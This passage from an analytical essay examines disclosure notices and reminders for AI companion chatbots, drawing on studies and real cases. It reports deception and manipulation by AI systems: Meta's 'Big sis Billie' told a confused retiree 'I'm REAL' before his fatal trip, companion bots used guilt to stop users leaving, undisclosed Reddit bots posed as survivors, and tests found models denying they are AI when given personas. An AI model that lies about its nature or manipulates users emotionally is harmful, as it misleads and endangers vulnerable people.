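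Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, looked for attachment directly in 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers. The posters described companions as a source of comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also described dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that knowing the AI was artificial "did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief, or distress".

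That conclusion is sound for the people who wrote the posts, but it doesn't show how many teenagers are affected. The researchers started with nearly 900,000 posts and selected those that contained relevant keywords, giving extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress. A teenager who enjoyed chatting with a character for a month and then lost interest would rarely appear in the sample. The researchers also couldn't verify anyone's age, so they used a language model to estimate it from clues such as references to parents and exams.

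Lawmakers justify hourly reminders by saying that chatbots blur the line between human and artificial interaction for minors. The teenagers who wrote these posts mostly seem to have known they were talking to an AI, and were distressed anyway. Other teenagers may be more confused, and younger children more so, but a trial would have to test that.

### Behaviour, motives and the label

The effect of a chatbot's behaviour on attachment can be compared only roughly with the effect of an AI label. In the closeness experiment with German students, the label lowered closeness by 0.45 points on a nine-point scale, or about 6% of the scale's range. Relationship-seeking models raised sadness at parting by 6% of its scale and the feeling of being understood by 10%. These effects are similar in size, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that behaviour matters far more than the label.

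The label and the chatbot's behaviour differ more in when they affect users. The label seems to have most of its effect at the first meeting, whereas the chatbot's behaviour affects informed users in every conversation. A company can also adjust that behaviour. If a notice made users feel slightly less close to the chatbot, the company could make the chatbot slightly warmer and perhaps offset the loss, but nobody has tested the two together over several weeks.

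De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which had chatbots that used emotional manipulation to keep users from leaving when they tried to say goodbye. One example was "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with members of the public, such messages made people stay longer. De Freitas argues that they work by making users feel responsible for a companion in distress, so leaving feels like abandoning someone as well as giving up a source of comfort. Lawmakers can restrict such messages for adults without deciding whether attachment itself is bad.

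In the Replika trial, people who began with a stronger wish for company and support attributed more human qualities to the chatbot over the following three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness at the start made no difference. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that some lonely people have stopped looking for company, while those who want it are more inclined to see a mind in the chatbot. The correlation can't establish that the wish came first, but they also cite a 2008 experiment by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which people who were told they were likely to end up alone then saw more of a mind in machines.

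Much of the relationship may even come from the user rather than the chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already had an AI companion a generic chatbot with no special personality to talk to once a week. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. About a quarter of the participants dropped out, and those who saw nothing in the generic chatbot may have been the most likely to leave.

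If that result holds up, limits on the most manipulative products would not prevent all attachment, because people who want a companion can make one out of a fairly bland chatbot. A notice would not remove their wish for one either. A woman who opens Theo because she wants someone to talk to will still want that after reading that he is an AI.

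## Cases in which the truth came late or was contradicted

Researchers can't ethically let people confide for weeks in a chatbot they believe is human. But outside the laboratory, some people have found out late that an AI wrote what they were reading, and others have asked a chatbot whether it was real and got a false answer. A few of these cases are documented well enough to establish what the person was told, when, and by whom.

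A case can prove that a failure happens and often show how. But journalists and courts mostly hear about cases that went badly, so a few cases can't establish how common the failure is. And no one can rerun a case with a better notice to see whether it would have ended differently.

### Koko's AI-assisted messages

Koko is a free service on which people in distress ask other users for support. In a brief experiment, the people replying could have OpenAI's language model GPT-3 draft a message, which they could edit, send or reject. Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced the results on Twitter on 6 January 2023. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* reports that the experiment involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. People rated the AI-drafted messages significantly higher than those humans wrote alone, and replies came in half the time.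 But Morris said the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," he wrote in a tweet quoted by Relevant.

Critics took this to mean that Koko had deceived vulnerable people and told them afterwards. Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding. He said Koko explained the AI's role when users signed up, and each message the AI had helped with carried the line "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist updated its article, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), after he clarified the details. The angry people in Gizmodo's report were Twitter users rather than Koko users, although Gizmodo also questioned how well Koko had informed the people it was helping.

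Morris's two accounts are hard to reconcile, because if every message carried the label, it is unclear what people learned later. Perhaps they had not taken the label in, like the one in seven participants in Festor and colleagues' experiment who forgot an AI label within minutes. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* gives another version, in which users could often tell for themselves. Morris gave no figures for the change in people's reactions, so the Koko case is weak evidence about the effects of a late revelation. It is better evidence that a company can believe it has told its users something while outsiders, and perhaps some users, believe it has not.

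### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

University of Zurich researchers deceived members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts to see whether the replies changed people's minds (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The bots made more than a thousand comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that some of the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The bots also tailored their arguments to members' previous Reddit posts, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

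After the study ended, the researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about it and proposed a "debrief" with the community. In their email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify "disobeying the rules". The moderators told everyone else in a public post on 26 April 2025. Someone who had argued with a bot in November would therefore have learned the truth about five months later, and only if she still read the forum or the news.

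The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. They also wrote that people do not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". That objection applies even if a member never changed her mind, because someone can be wronged without being harmed. But the moderators were speaking for the forum, and some people who had argued with the bots may have minded less.

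Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning. The university then promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such research. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reported that the researchers decided not to publish their results. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action.

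The members got an explanation, an apology with a justification, and an assurance that the results would stay unpublished. That assurance resembles a deceived research participant's right to withdraw her data, except that nobody asked the members individually what they wanted. The explanation had one advantage over an ordinary debriefing, because it came from moderators who had not lied to anyone and members had little reason to suspect another trick.

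Even if the announcement is believable, each member has to find out whether the trauma counsellor who answered her was one of the researchers' accounts before she can correct her own false belief. She then has to decide whether to keep the opinion she formed. Any sound argument the counsellor made is still sound, but if he persuaded her by describing patients he claimed to have treated, she has lost her evidence. The experiments on false beliefs suggest that she may keep the opinion anyway.

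### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

A late revelation at least replaces a falsehood with the truth. But Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, had a chat window that showed both the truth that he was talking to an AI and the false claim that he was talking to a real person. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the Reuters journalist Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case from the family's account and the full chat transcript.

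Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. He came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created, on Facebook Messenger. Meta displayed the text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." above the first message, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed this notice off the screen. "AI" remained in small type under Billie's name, and her picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic.

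The chatbot flirted with Wongbandue, said it had feelings for him and proposed that they meet. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him an address in New York. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, but on the evening of 25 March he hurried out to catch a train there. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

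Nobody who knew that Billie was an AI had told Wongbandue. His family thought a swindler was luring him to the city, and found the messages only when they looked at his phone the next day. His daughter recognised at once that Billie was an AI, but when she told her mother, her mother replied, "It's a what?" People can understand the label "AI" only if they already know what the letters mean, and Wongbandue may not have. The longer notice was not much clearer for someone in his state, because a real woman could also send AI-generated messages.

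His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That is plausible, since he asked more than once whether it was real and evidently cared about the answer. But he was confused, and he resisted everyone's attempts to stop him that day, so we can't know whether an honest answer would have kept him at home. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Meta's rules did not prohibit the false answer. The company's internal chatbot standards, a document of more than 200 pages that Horwitz obtained, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Four months after the death, Meta's personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

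IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that Governor Hochul of New York blamed Meta, pointed to her state's disclosure law and urged Congress to pass something similar. New York's law might have helped a little, because it requires a plainer message than Meta's, saying that the user is not communicating with a human. But Meta already displayed a notice at the start, and the whole transcript is only about a thousand words long, so the law's reminder after three hours of continuous conversation might never have appeared. Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human addresses the failure in this case more directly.

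### How often models deny being AI

Some developers have stricter rules than Meta's. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, for example, its Claude models should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing a character. *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of AI in romance scams, describes truthful disclosure when asked as a central safeguard that people expect of commercial models.

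That study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), also tested the safeguard on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers instructed each model to keep up a human persona, then gave it five questions or challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

Most companies, unlike swindlers, presumably would not give such an instruction. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, therefore compared several kinds of instruction. They asked six text models 20 versions of the identity question. When told only to be helpful assistants, most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When given a simple character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most disclosed it less than 50% of the time, although the instruction did not require them to lie.

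Gausen and colleagues wrote their own questions, but *RealityTest* (2026), a larger project from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected questions from 784 people in 49 countries. The researchers described a conversation and asked people what they would write next to find out whether the other party was an AI. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. Estimated disclosure rates ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of all the graded answers, about 45% disclosed that the model was an AI, 35% claimed it was human and 20% were evasive.

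*RealityTest* also tested the three best text models and the three best speech models with varied instructions. The table shows those results alongside those of Gausen and colleagues.

| Instruction to the model | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, six best models |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Almost 100% disclosed in most models | 75% to 91% |
| Play a role | Under 50% in most models | 52% to 78% |
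| Play a role and stay in character | Lower | Lower |
| Do not admit to being an AI | Below 1.5% in all models | 3% to 27% |

With one sentence, a company can therefore stop a chatbot from answering honestly or, less reliably, encourage it to do so. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, had 16 models play a neurosurgeon and asked about their expertise, without directly asking whether they were AI. About 23% of answers acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. Adding an instruction to answer honestly if asked about their true nature raised this to 67%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26%. But when Gausen and colleagues combined an instruction to disclose with one forbidding it, disclosure stayed below 25%.

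In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Even for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least effective direct questions got an honest answer only about 40% of the time. A user who asks once and is told that her correspondent is human may have received a false answer because of how she phrased the question, and she has no way of knowing that.

Disclosure also varied with the setting. Models playing an AI companion disclosed that they were AI in about 61% of cases, but models playing someone on a dating site did so in only 17%. The companion's user knew from the start that she was talking to an AI, while the person on the dating site probably did not, so the models disclosed less often when it would have told the user something new.

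People on dating sites are also less inclined to ask what they are talking to. Only 31% of the responses *RealityTest* collected were direct questions about identity, and dating scenarios produced fewer of them, probably because the question could offend a real match. Some people asked for a video call instead. The researchers had told participants to find out what they were talking to, so the share of ordinary users who ask outright is probably even lower.

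These rates don't measure how likely a given app is to lie to its users. The researchers queried the models directly and wrote the roles themselves, while a company can add its own instructions and filters. Developers have also released newer models since. No real person was waiting for an answer in the tests, either. A model playing a companion may treat "Are you human?" as a line in a story that the user has chosen, and sometimes that would be correct. That interpretation was less justified for Wongbandue's chatbot, since he never expressed any wish for romantic role-play in the transcript.

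### Sewell Setzer and the on-screen disclaimer

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google. The following account of his use of the app comes from her allegations, which the judge took as true only to decide whether the case could proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, order of 21 May 2025).

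Garcia alleged that Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and became addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mainly to characters imitating people from *Game of Thrones*. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them, that he felt he had fallen in love, and that both he and the character became very depressed when they were apart. Garcia's lawyers also alleged that many Character.AI characters would "insist that they are real people" when users asked.

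Throughout, Character.AI displayed a line in its chats reminding users that everything the characters said was made up. A company spokesperson told Reuters that it prominently informs users that its characters aren't real people. But its Google Play description promised characters that "hear you, understand you and remember you", according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*.

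Taken literally, the disclaimer covered more than the notices that the new state laws require, because if everything a character says is made up, so is its sadness when the user is away. Sewell's journal suggests that he believed in the sadness anyway, although he may have been playing along with the story. The disclaimer was general, and a general debriefing did not stop Greenspan and Loftus's students from misremembering the red jacket. A boy who has read that everything is made up may not apply that to a particular character's messages about longing for him.

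The disclaimer also did not address the danger that Garcia was suing over. In the complaint for *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), Garcia argued that the company had failed to warn children and parents that using the app could cause mental and physical harm. A company can tell every user that its characters are fictional without warning anyone that some users find it hard to stop talking to them.

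Judge Anne Conway let the claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability go forward but dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). The parties later settled on confidential terms, so no court has found that the app caused Sewell's death, that its characters claimed to be real, or that the disclaimer was inadequate. After the judge's order, the company mentioned "updated prominent disclaimers" among its safety features in a statement to Futurism. We can't tell from the case whether a more prominent disclaimer would have made any difference to Sewell.

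### A notice beside the conversation and an answer within it

A notice and a label beside the conversation identified the chatbot as AI, but it told Wongbandue that it was a real person. He seems to have believed it. The company's notice should have been more credible, but it was the same for every user and appeared before he had any doubts. The chatbot, which he had grown fond of, answered when he asked and told him what he hoped to hear.

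An honest answer would have had the same advantages, which is part of Gausen and colleagues' case for training models to disclose that they are AI whenever someone directly asks. They add that scammers can leave a label off a website and that a phone call has nowhere to display one. Character.AI's label, "This is A.I.", was in small type when they looked in January 2026. Disclosing on request also preserves the fiction for users who want it. A woman who has asked her companion chatbot to play a ship's doctor can keep talking to the doctor, and can step outside the story whenever she wants by asking what he is.

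A rule that chatbots must answer truthfully when asked if they are AI doesn't help a deceived user who never suspects anything, and *RealityTest* participants often preferred an indirect test to a plain question. A notice reaches people who would never think to ask, so the two requirements protect different users. But the notice loses much of its value if the chatbot contradicts it.

A chatbot or the app around it may contradict the notice without anyone asking. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025, recording what a new user would see. They found 46 places where an app presented a character as able to act in the physical world, for instance by suggesting a walk or a coffee together, and 61 where it implied that the character had emotions, desires or other inner states. Replika offered a diary of what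 the companion "did" and "thought" while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues used each app only briefly, so the counts don't show how often users see such content over months of use, but they do show that a user can encounter it almost immediately.

Users who know they are talking to an AI hear such claims too. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, several participants described companions that insisted they were "real", and one found this very convincing. Another said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists." If he asked whether she was an AI, he would get an honest answer but learn nothing new from it.

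He probably cares more about whether she thinks about him or minds when he leaves. Gausen and colleagues deliberately limited their rule to questions about whether the chatbot is human or AI, and *RealityTest* scored models only on whether they identified themselves as AI. A companion that replied "Yes, I'm an AI, and I've been waiting for you all day" would have satisfied both.

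## When to tell people, and how often

Meta put its notice above the first message to Thongbue Wongbandue, and the chatbot's replies soon pushed it off the screen. Even an accurate notice can do little good if it appears at the wrong time, or if it appears only once and the user needs it again later. Experiments on false memories and false news have compared early and late corrections. Researchers disagree about whether repeated reminders help people who already know they are talking to an AI.

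### Warnings about a false account

In memory experiments like Greenspan and Loftus's, people witness an event and then read false details about it. In 1982, Edith Greene and colleagues warned some participants before they read the misleading account and others afterward, telling them that the police cadet who wrote it was inexperienced. Blank and Launay (2014) report in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* that only the earlier warning reduced errors, and that it did not eliminate them. Participants who got the earlier warning also spent more time reading the account, according to Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*.

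Later research mostly supports early warnings. *Effects of Post-Warning Specificity on Memory Performance and Confidence* (Higham, Blank and Luna, 2017) describes them as generally very effective, most likely because people can spot the errors as they read, and describes the evidence on later warnings as more mixed.

Late warnings work better than the 1982 result suggests. Blank and Launay combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people just before the memory test. Without a warning, people gave a false detail 42% of the time if the false account had suggested it and 18% of the time if it had not. With a warning, the figures were 28.5% and 19.5%, so the gap shrank from about 25 percentage points to nine. In three of the papers, the researchers also explained why they had planted the errors, much as they would in a debriefing, and the false account no longer had a significant effect.

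Blank and Launay left early warnings out of their analysis, so it can't show whether early or late warnings work better. Karanian and colleagues warned 21 people before they heard a misleading account of a burglary in a film and 22 people afterwards. Both groups were less likely to accept the false details than 22 people who got no warning, but the groups were too small to show which warning worked better.

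A warning's content can matter as much as its timing. Higham and colleagues told all their participants, after the fact, that an account contained errors. For half the participants, the researchers also marked in red the test questions that the errors affected. The errors still influenced people who got only the general warning, but not those who saw the marked questions. As with the red jacket in Greenspan and Loftus's experiment, people needed to know which of their beliefs was in doubt.

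### Corrections to headlines and articles

In experiments on news, later corrections have worked better. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it beside the headline, and some saw it just after reading and rating the headline. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

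Tags shown after the headline reduced misjudgements by 25.3% compared with no tags, and tags shown beside it reduced them by 8.6%. Tags shown before the headline increased misjudgements by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other.

Brashier and colleagues compare the later tag to feedback on a test. Someone who has just judged a headline learns whether she was right, and a surprising answer is easier to remember. Someone who sees "false" first may pay too little attention to the headline to connect it with the tag. They warn that the advantage may shrink when people scroll through their feeds without judging what they read.

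A larger experiment, *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, also found that correcting misinformation afterwards worked better than warning people beforehand, but only slightly. It tested 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland with misinformation about climate change or COVID-19. Both the corrections and the warnings, which described common misleading strategies, made people less vulnerable to the misinformation.

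*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on warnings about AI, with 1,223 participants. Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of cutting taxes for the rich. Some first read an explanation of why AI-generated information can be biased or false. The explanation lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A correction after the article did reduce its influence, but only the explanation and correction together eliminated it.

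In the first of these experiments, the article was about as influential when the byline named ChatGPT as when it named a human. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", also had no significant effect. A user can evidently know that an AI wrote something, distrust AI in general, and still accept what it wrote.

### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible if an early warning mainly helps people who can check what they are about to read. The eyewitness has seen the event, so a warning prompts her to compare the account with her own memory. The person reading a news headline has no memory of the event, and most readers of the economics article had no detailed knowledge of the subject. They need someone to tell them what is false, and then they have to remember it.

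Brashier and colleagues also waited a week before testing people's memory, whereas in most of the papers Blank and Launay reviewed, the test came within 15 minutes of the false account. None of these studies varied both the delay and what people could check, so this explanation remains untested.

A deceived user is more like the newsreader. If a dating site shows her a notice that "Daniel" is an AI before his first message, she has no earlier memory of him to compare with what he writes. She has to remember the notice when he describes his kitchen a week later. That is a reason to repeat it soon after the conversation starts, when she has begun to form an impression of him.

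The results on headlines don't justify postponing the first notice. The later tags came immediately after each headline, so nobody had time to act on a false one. A woman who learns after three weeks that Daniel is a chatbot may remember it better, but by then she may have sent him money.

A site could label the profile before the first message and add a plain notice after the first few replies. Spearing and colleagues' result somewhat supports combining an early message with a later one, although their participants read an article rather than talking to anyone. Better timing alone will not make a vague notice effective, as Clayton and colleagues found when they debriefed people earlier.

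### Where people will see it

A well-timed notice doesn't inform a user who has to open another page to read it and never does. McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, tested this with 11,943 students in New Zealand who had taken part in an online study of drinking. The researchers had told some students they were completing two surveys and others they were in a trial of alcohol education, but had given all of them the same information about alcohol.

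The researchers emailed the students afterwards, putting the explanation in the email itself for half of them and behind a link for the rest. Only 1,427 of the 5,892 students who got the link (24.2%) opened the page, and half of those had it open for about 36 seconds or less. The researchers had formally provided a debriefing, but about three quarters of this group never saw it.

Nobody could measure how many students read the explanation in the email. Students who received the link were about twice as likely to go on to the study's results (8.7% compared with 4.1%). But McCambridge and colleagues considered the overall uptake unacceptably low, and said that if other studies confirmed this, they might prefer to put the explanation in the email.

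The students had little reason to click, because the email's subject line was "Information for Participants" and the message did not mention that anyone had misled them. A user who already doubts that Daniel is real would probably be more curious. But a user who is sure he is a real man has no reason to open a link called "About this profile", and she is the one who needs the information. The disclosure should therefore be in the conversation or right beside it.

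### What repetition can add

People can accept a correction and later forget it. Brashier and colleagues think their participants stored both the false headline and its correction in memory, and that the memory of the correction faded over time. If so, a deceived user who has read one notice may need another, especially since some of Festor and colleagues' participants lost track of an AI label within minutes.

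People pay less attention to a signal that repeats without adding new information. Psychologists call this habituation, and most people know it from security warnings that they close without reading. A reminder that appears in the same words every three hours seems vulnerable to it, as does an opening notice that a daily user has seen two hundred times.

Varying a reminder's wording or position might help for a while, but it would not make the reminder more informative. Gambling sites also use pop-up messages to interrupt long sessions, and these can show a player how long she has been playing and how much she has lost. She may not have kept track of either. A reminder that a companion chatbot is an AI repeats something its user already knew when she named it. If the aim is to interrupt a long session, the app could instead show her that she has been chatting for three hours.

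### The argument that reminders may backfire

In a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders that a chatbot is AI may be ineffective for people who knowingly seek one out, and may even harm some of them. Campos-Castillo said in an interview that there was "no clear evidence" that reminders stop people from becoming attached (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*).

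Laestadius and Campos-Castillo observe that people who are attached to chatbots usually know they are talking to a machine. They argue that this knowledge can encourage people to confide, because a machine will not judge them, tease them or gossip about them at school. Confiding in turn strengthens attachment, so a reminder could increase the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent. It could also lead people to reveal more to a company that does not have a therapist's duty of confidentiality.

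Their other concern is distress. Some users get comfort from a chatbot but are also sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* that someone who feels isolated may feel even more alone when reminded that her one source of support is not a person. The two researchers fear that, in the most extreme case, a vulnerable user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

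The evidence for these claims varies a great deal.

| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users know the chatbot is an AI | Interviews, forum posts and trials lasting several weeks | Well supported for the people studied, though some lose sight of it at times |
| People confide more in a known machine | Some people revealed more, or feared judgement less, when they thought no human was listening; German students used the same share of personal words either way | Mixed |
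| Confiding strengthens attachment | Decades of research, according to Campos-Castillo; in Kirk and colleagues' trial, emotional topics increased reliance on the AI | Fairly well supported |
| A reminder makes informed users confide more | An inference from the two claims above | Not tested in the experiments described here |
| A reminder distresses isolated users | Users' own accounts of sadness on remembering what their companion is | Plausible, but how often it happens is unknown |
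| A reminder could lead to suicidal thoughts | A young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot | Speculative, since nothing in the published account links the death to a reminder |

The argument about confiding is weakest where it moves from the effect of knowing that one is talking to a machine to the effect of being reminded of it. Experiments on confiding compare people who think they are talking to a machine with people who think a human is listening. Theo's user already thinks she is talking to a machine, so she may already confide as freely as that belief allows. If a reminder tells her nothing new, it can neither weaken her attachment nor make her confide more.

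Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could answer that a reminder makes a user think about something she already knows. This is reasonable and would also explain the distress. But the reminder could also briefly interrupt the feeling of talking to a person, as lawmakers hope it will. An experiment would have to show which effect is larger.

The evidence on distress has a similar gap. Interviewed for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026), Laestadius said that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after their chatbot behaved very differently from what they expected. These accounts show that a sudden break in the illusion can be dangerous. But those users saw the companion itself change, which is probably much more upsetting than a line of text from the company that leaves the companion unchanged.

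The wording could matter too. In Higley's interview, Campos-Castillo says New York's reminder includes the statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but that statement was in the earlier bill and is not in the enacted law. Laestadius told Kokal that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". A reminder that the companion can't feel human emotion would contradict that feeling, so it might weaken attachment more than the enacted reminder does, and it might also hurt people more.

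Neither researcher opposes disclosure in general. Laestadius told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about its status and that companies should not be allowed to market one ambiguously. She and Campos-Castillo want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them.

### The argument for reminders in the chat

Other researchers, at the University of British Columbia, think reminders within the chat that the bot is not human could help (UBC, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026). Karen Shen, who led the research, says some users don't know chatbots aren't real "because they're so convincing". If she is right, the claim that attached users already know they are talking to an AI has exceptions, and a reminder could correct some users' mistake.

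This advice is based on *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use. The entries show what people say about their habits, but the study did not test the effect of reminders. People who post that they may be addicted also differ from the many users who don't worry about addiction.

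Shen and colleagues describe three types of chatbot addiction, and a reminder may suit people with some types better than others. One type involves role-play in fantasy worlds, another an emotional bond with the chatbot, and the third an endless series of questions and answers. Someone who can't stop asking ChatGPT about history is unlikely to stop after reading that it isn't human. People with emotional bonds reported that building relationships offline helped them most. A reminder could include that advice, though it would be painful for someone who has nobody to call.

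According to Kokal, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in such notifications. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, conflicts most directly with Laestadius and Campos-Castillo. Li and colleagues consider a single label insufficient because users can treat a chatbot as having a mind even when they know it is artificial. They propose that apps remind users of the chatbot's limitations, "especially during emotionally intense exchanges", but say this proposal still needs validation.

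Laestadius and Campos-Castillo see the most risk in those same exchanges, and think reminders might do less harm in calmer ones. The two sides seem to have different users in mind. A user who gets so absorbed in a tearful conversation that she forgets Theo is a chatbot might benefit from a reminder then. Another user may be crying because the only one she can tell is a chatbot. She already knows what Theo is, so the reminder just repeats what is upsetting her.

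Both of these users are upset, so an app can tell them apart more easily by what they write than by their distress. A user who asks Theo which train he will be on has shown a false belief, so a specific correction makes sense. Someone who writes "I wish you were real" has shown that she knows the chatbot isn't real, so she may need help finding company or, if she is in danger, a crisis line. But reading messages this closely means monitoring intimate conversations, which carries the same risk of abuse as China's draft rule on signs of dependence.

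Besides reminders, Li and colleagues want companion apps to encourage coping skills and human support and to discourage users from relying on the chatbot alone. A message that mentions the chatbot's limits and suggests contacting a friend or a helpline may be kinder than one that reads only "You are not talking to a human".

Companies already time messages to keep customers from leaving. Shen and colleagues quote one that Character.AI showed to people who were deleting their accounts, warning them that they would lose "the love that we shared". A rule that requires reminders at fixed intervals leaves companies free to show such messages when a user is trying to leave.

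### How many notices a user would see

The dispute over reminders matters only for people who would receive them. Suppose Theo's user talks to him for 20 minutes at a time, eight times a day. New York doesn't require the opening notice more than once a day, so she might see only one. She never reaches the three-hour reminder, even if the app adds her sessions together instead of counting each as a separate interaction, because they total two hours and 40 minutes.

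Washington's law has no such daily limit. If each session is a new interaction, she would see eight opening notices a day there. The table shows the minimum number of notices, including opening ones, for her day and for that of someone who talks to a companion once, for three hours and 20 minutes.

| Pattern of use | New York | Washington, adult | Washington, minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 20-minute sessions, counted separately | 1 | 8 | 8 |
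| The same sessions, added together as one interaction | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One session of 3 hours 20 minutes | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The number of notices also changes if the time between sessions counts toward the three hours. Someone who starts at 8 a.m. would reach the three-hour mark by 11, after perhaps 40 minutes of actual conversation. An operator in Washington could cut an adult's notices from eight to one just by treating short gaps as part of the same interaction.

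None of these counts measures dependence well. A woman who turns to Theo eight times a day, whenever she feels uneasy, may rely on it more than someone who spends one long Sunday evening on a story with it, but she would get fewer notices under New York's three-hour rule. Whether that is good for her depends on whether reminders help or hurt.

The number of people the rule reaches therefore depends on how long they talk without a break. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial talked for five to ten minutes a day, so none of the conversations the researchers asked for would have set off a reminder. But paid participants are a poor guide to how long devoted users talk. Companies can measure session lengths, and regulators could ask for the figures before choosing a reminder interval.

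### Testing a reminder

Laestadius told Kokal that reminders are hard to study because the most important cases involve people in emotional crisis. Researchers can't easily reproduce a crisis in a laboratory, and an ethics board would be reluctant to approve trying. She would like companies to share their data and commit to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

Researchers could start with people who are at less risk. In a month-long trial like Kirk and colleagues', they could divide consenting users who know they are talking to an AI into three groups. One group would get the legal reminder, another a neutral suggestion to take a break, and the third no message. Without the neutral message, researchers couldn't tell whether a drop in use came from what the reminder said or from the interruption alone.

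Within the reminder group, the researchers could also vary whether the message appeared during small talk or while the user was discussing something personal. They would need to track distress, confiding and attachment separately, since Laestadius and Campos-Castillo predict that a reminder could increase all three. If a user becomes seriously distressed, the researchers should stop the reminders and offer human help.
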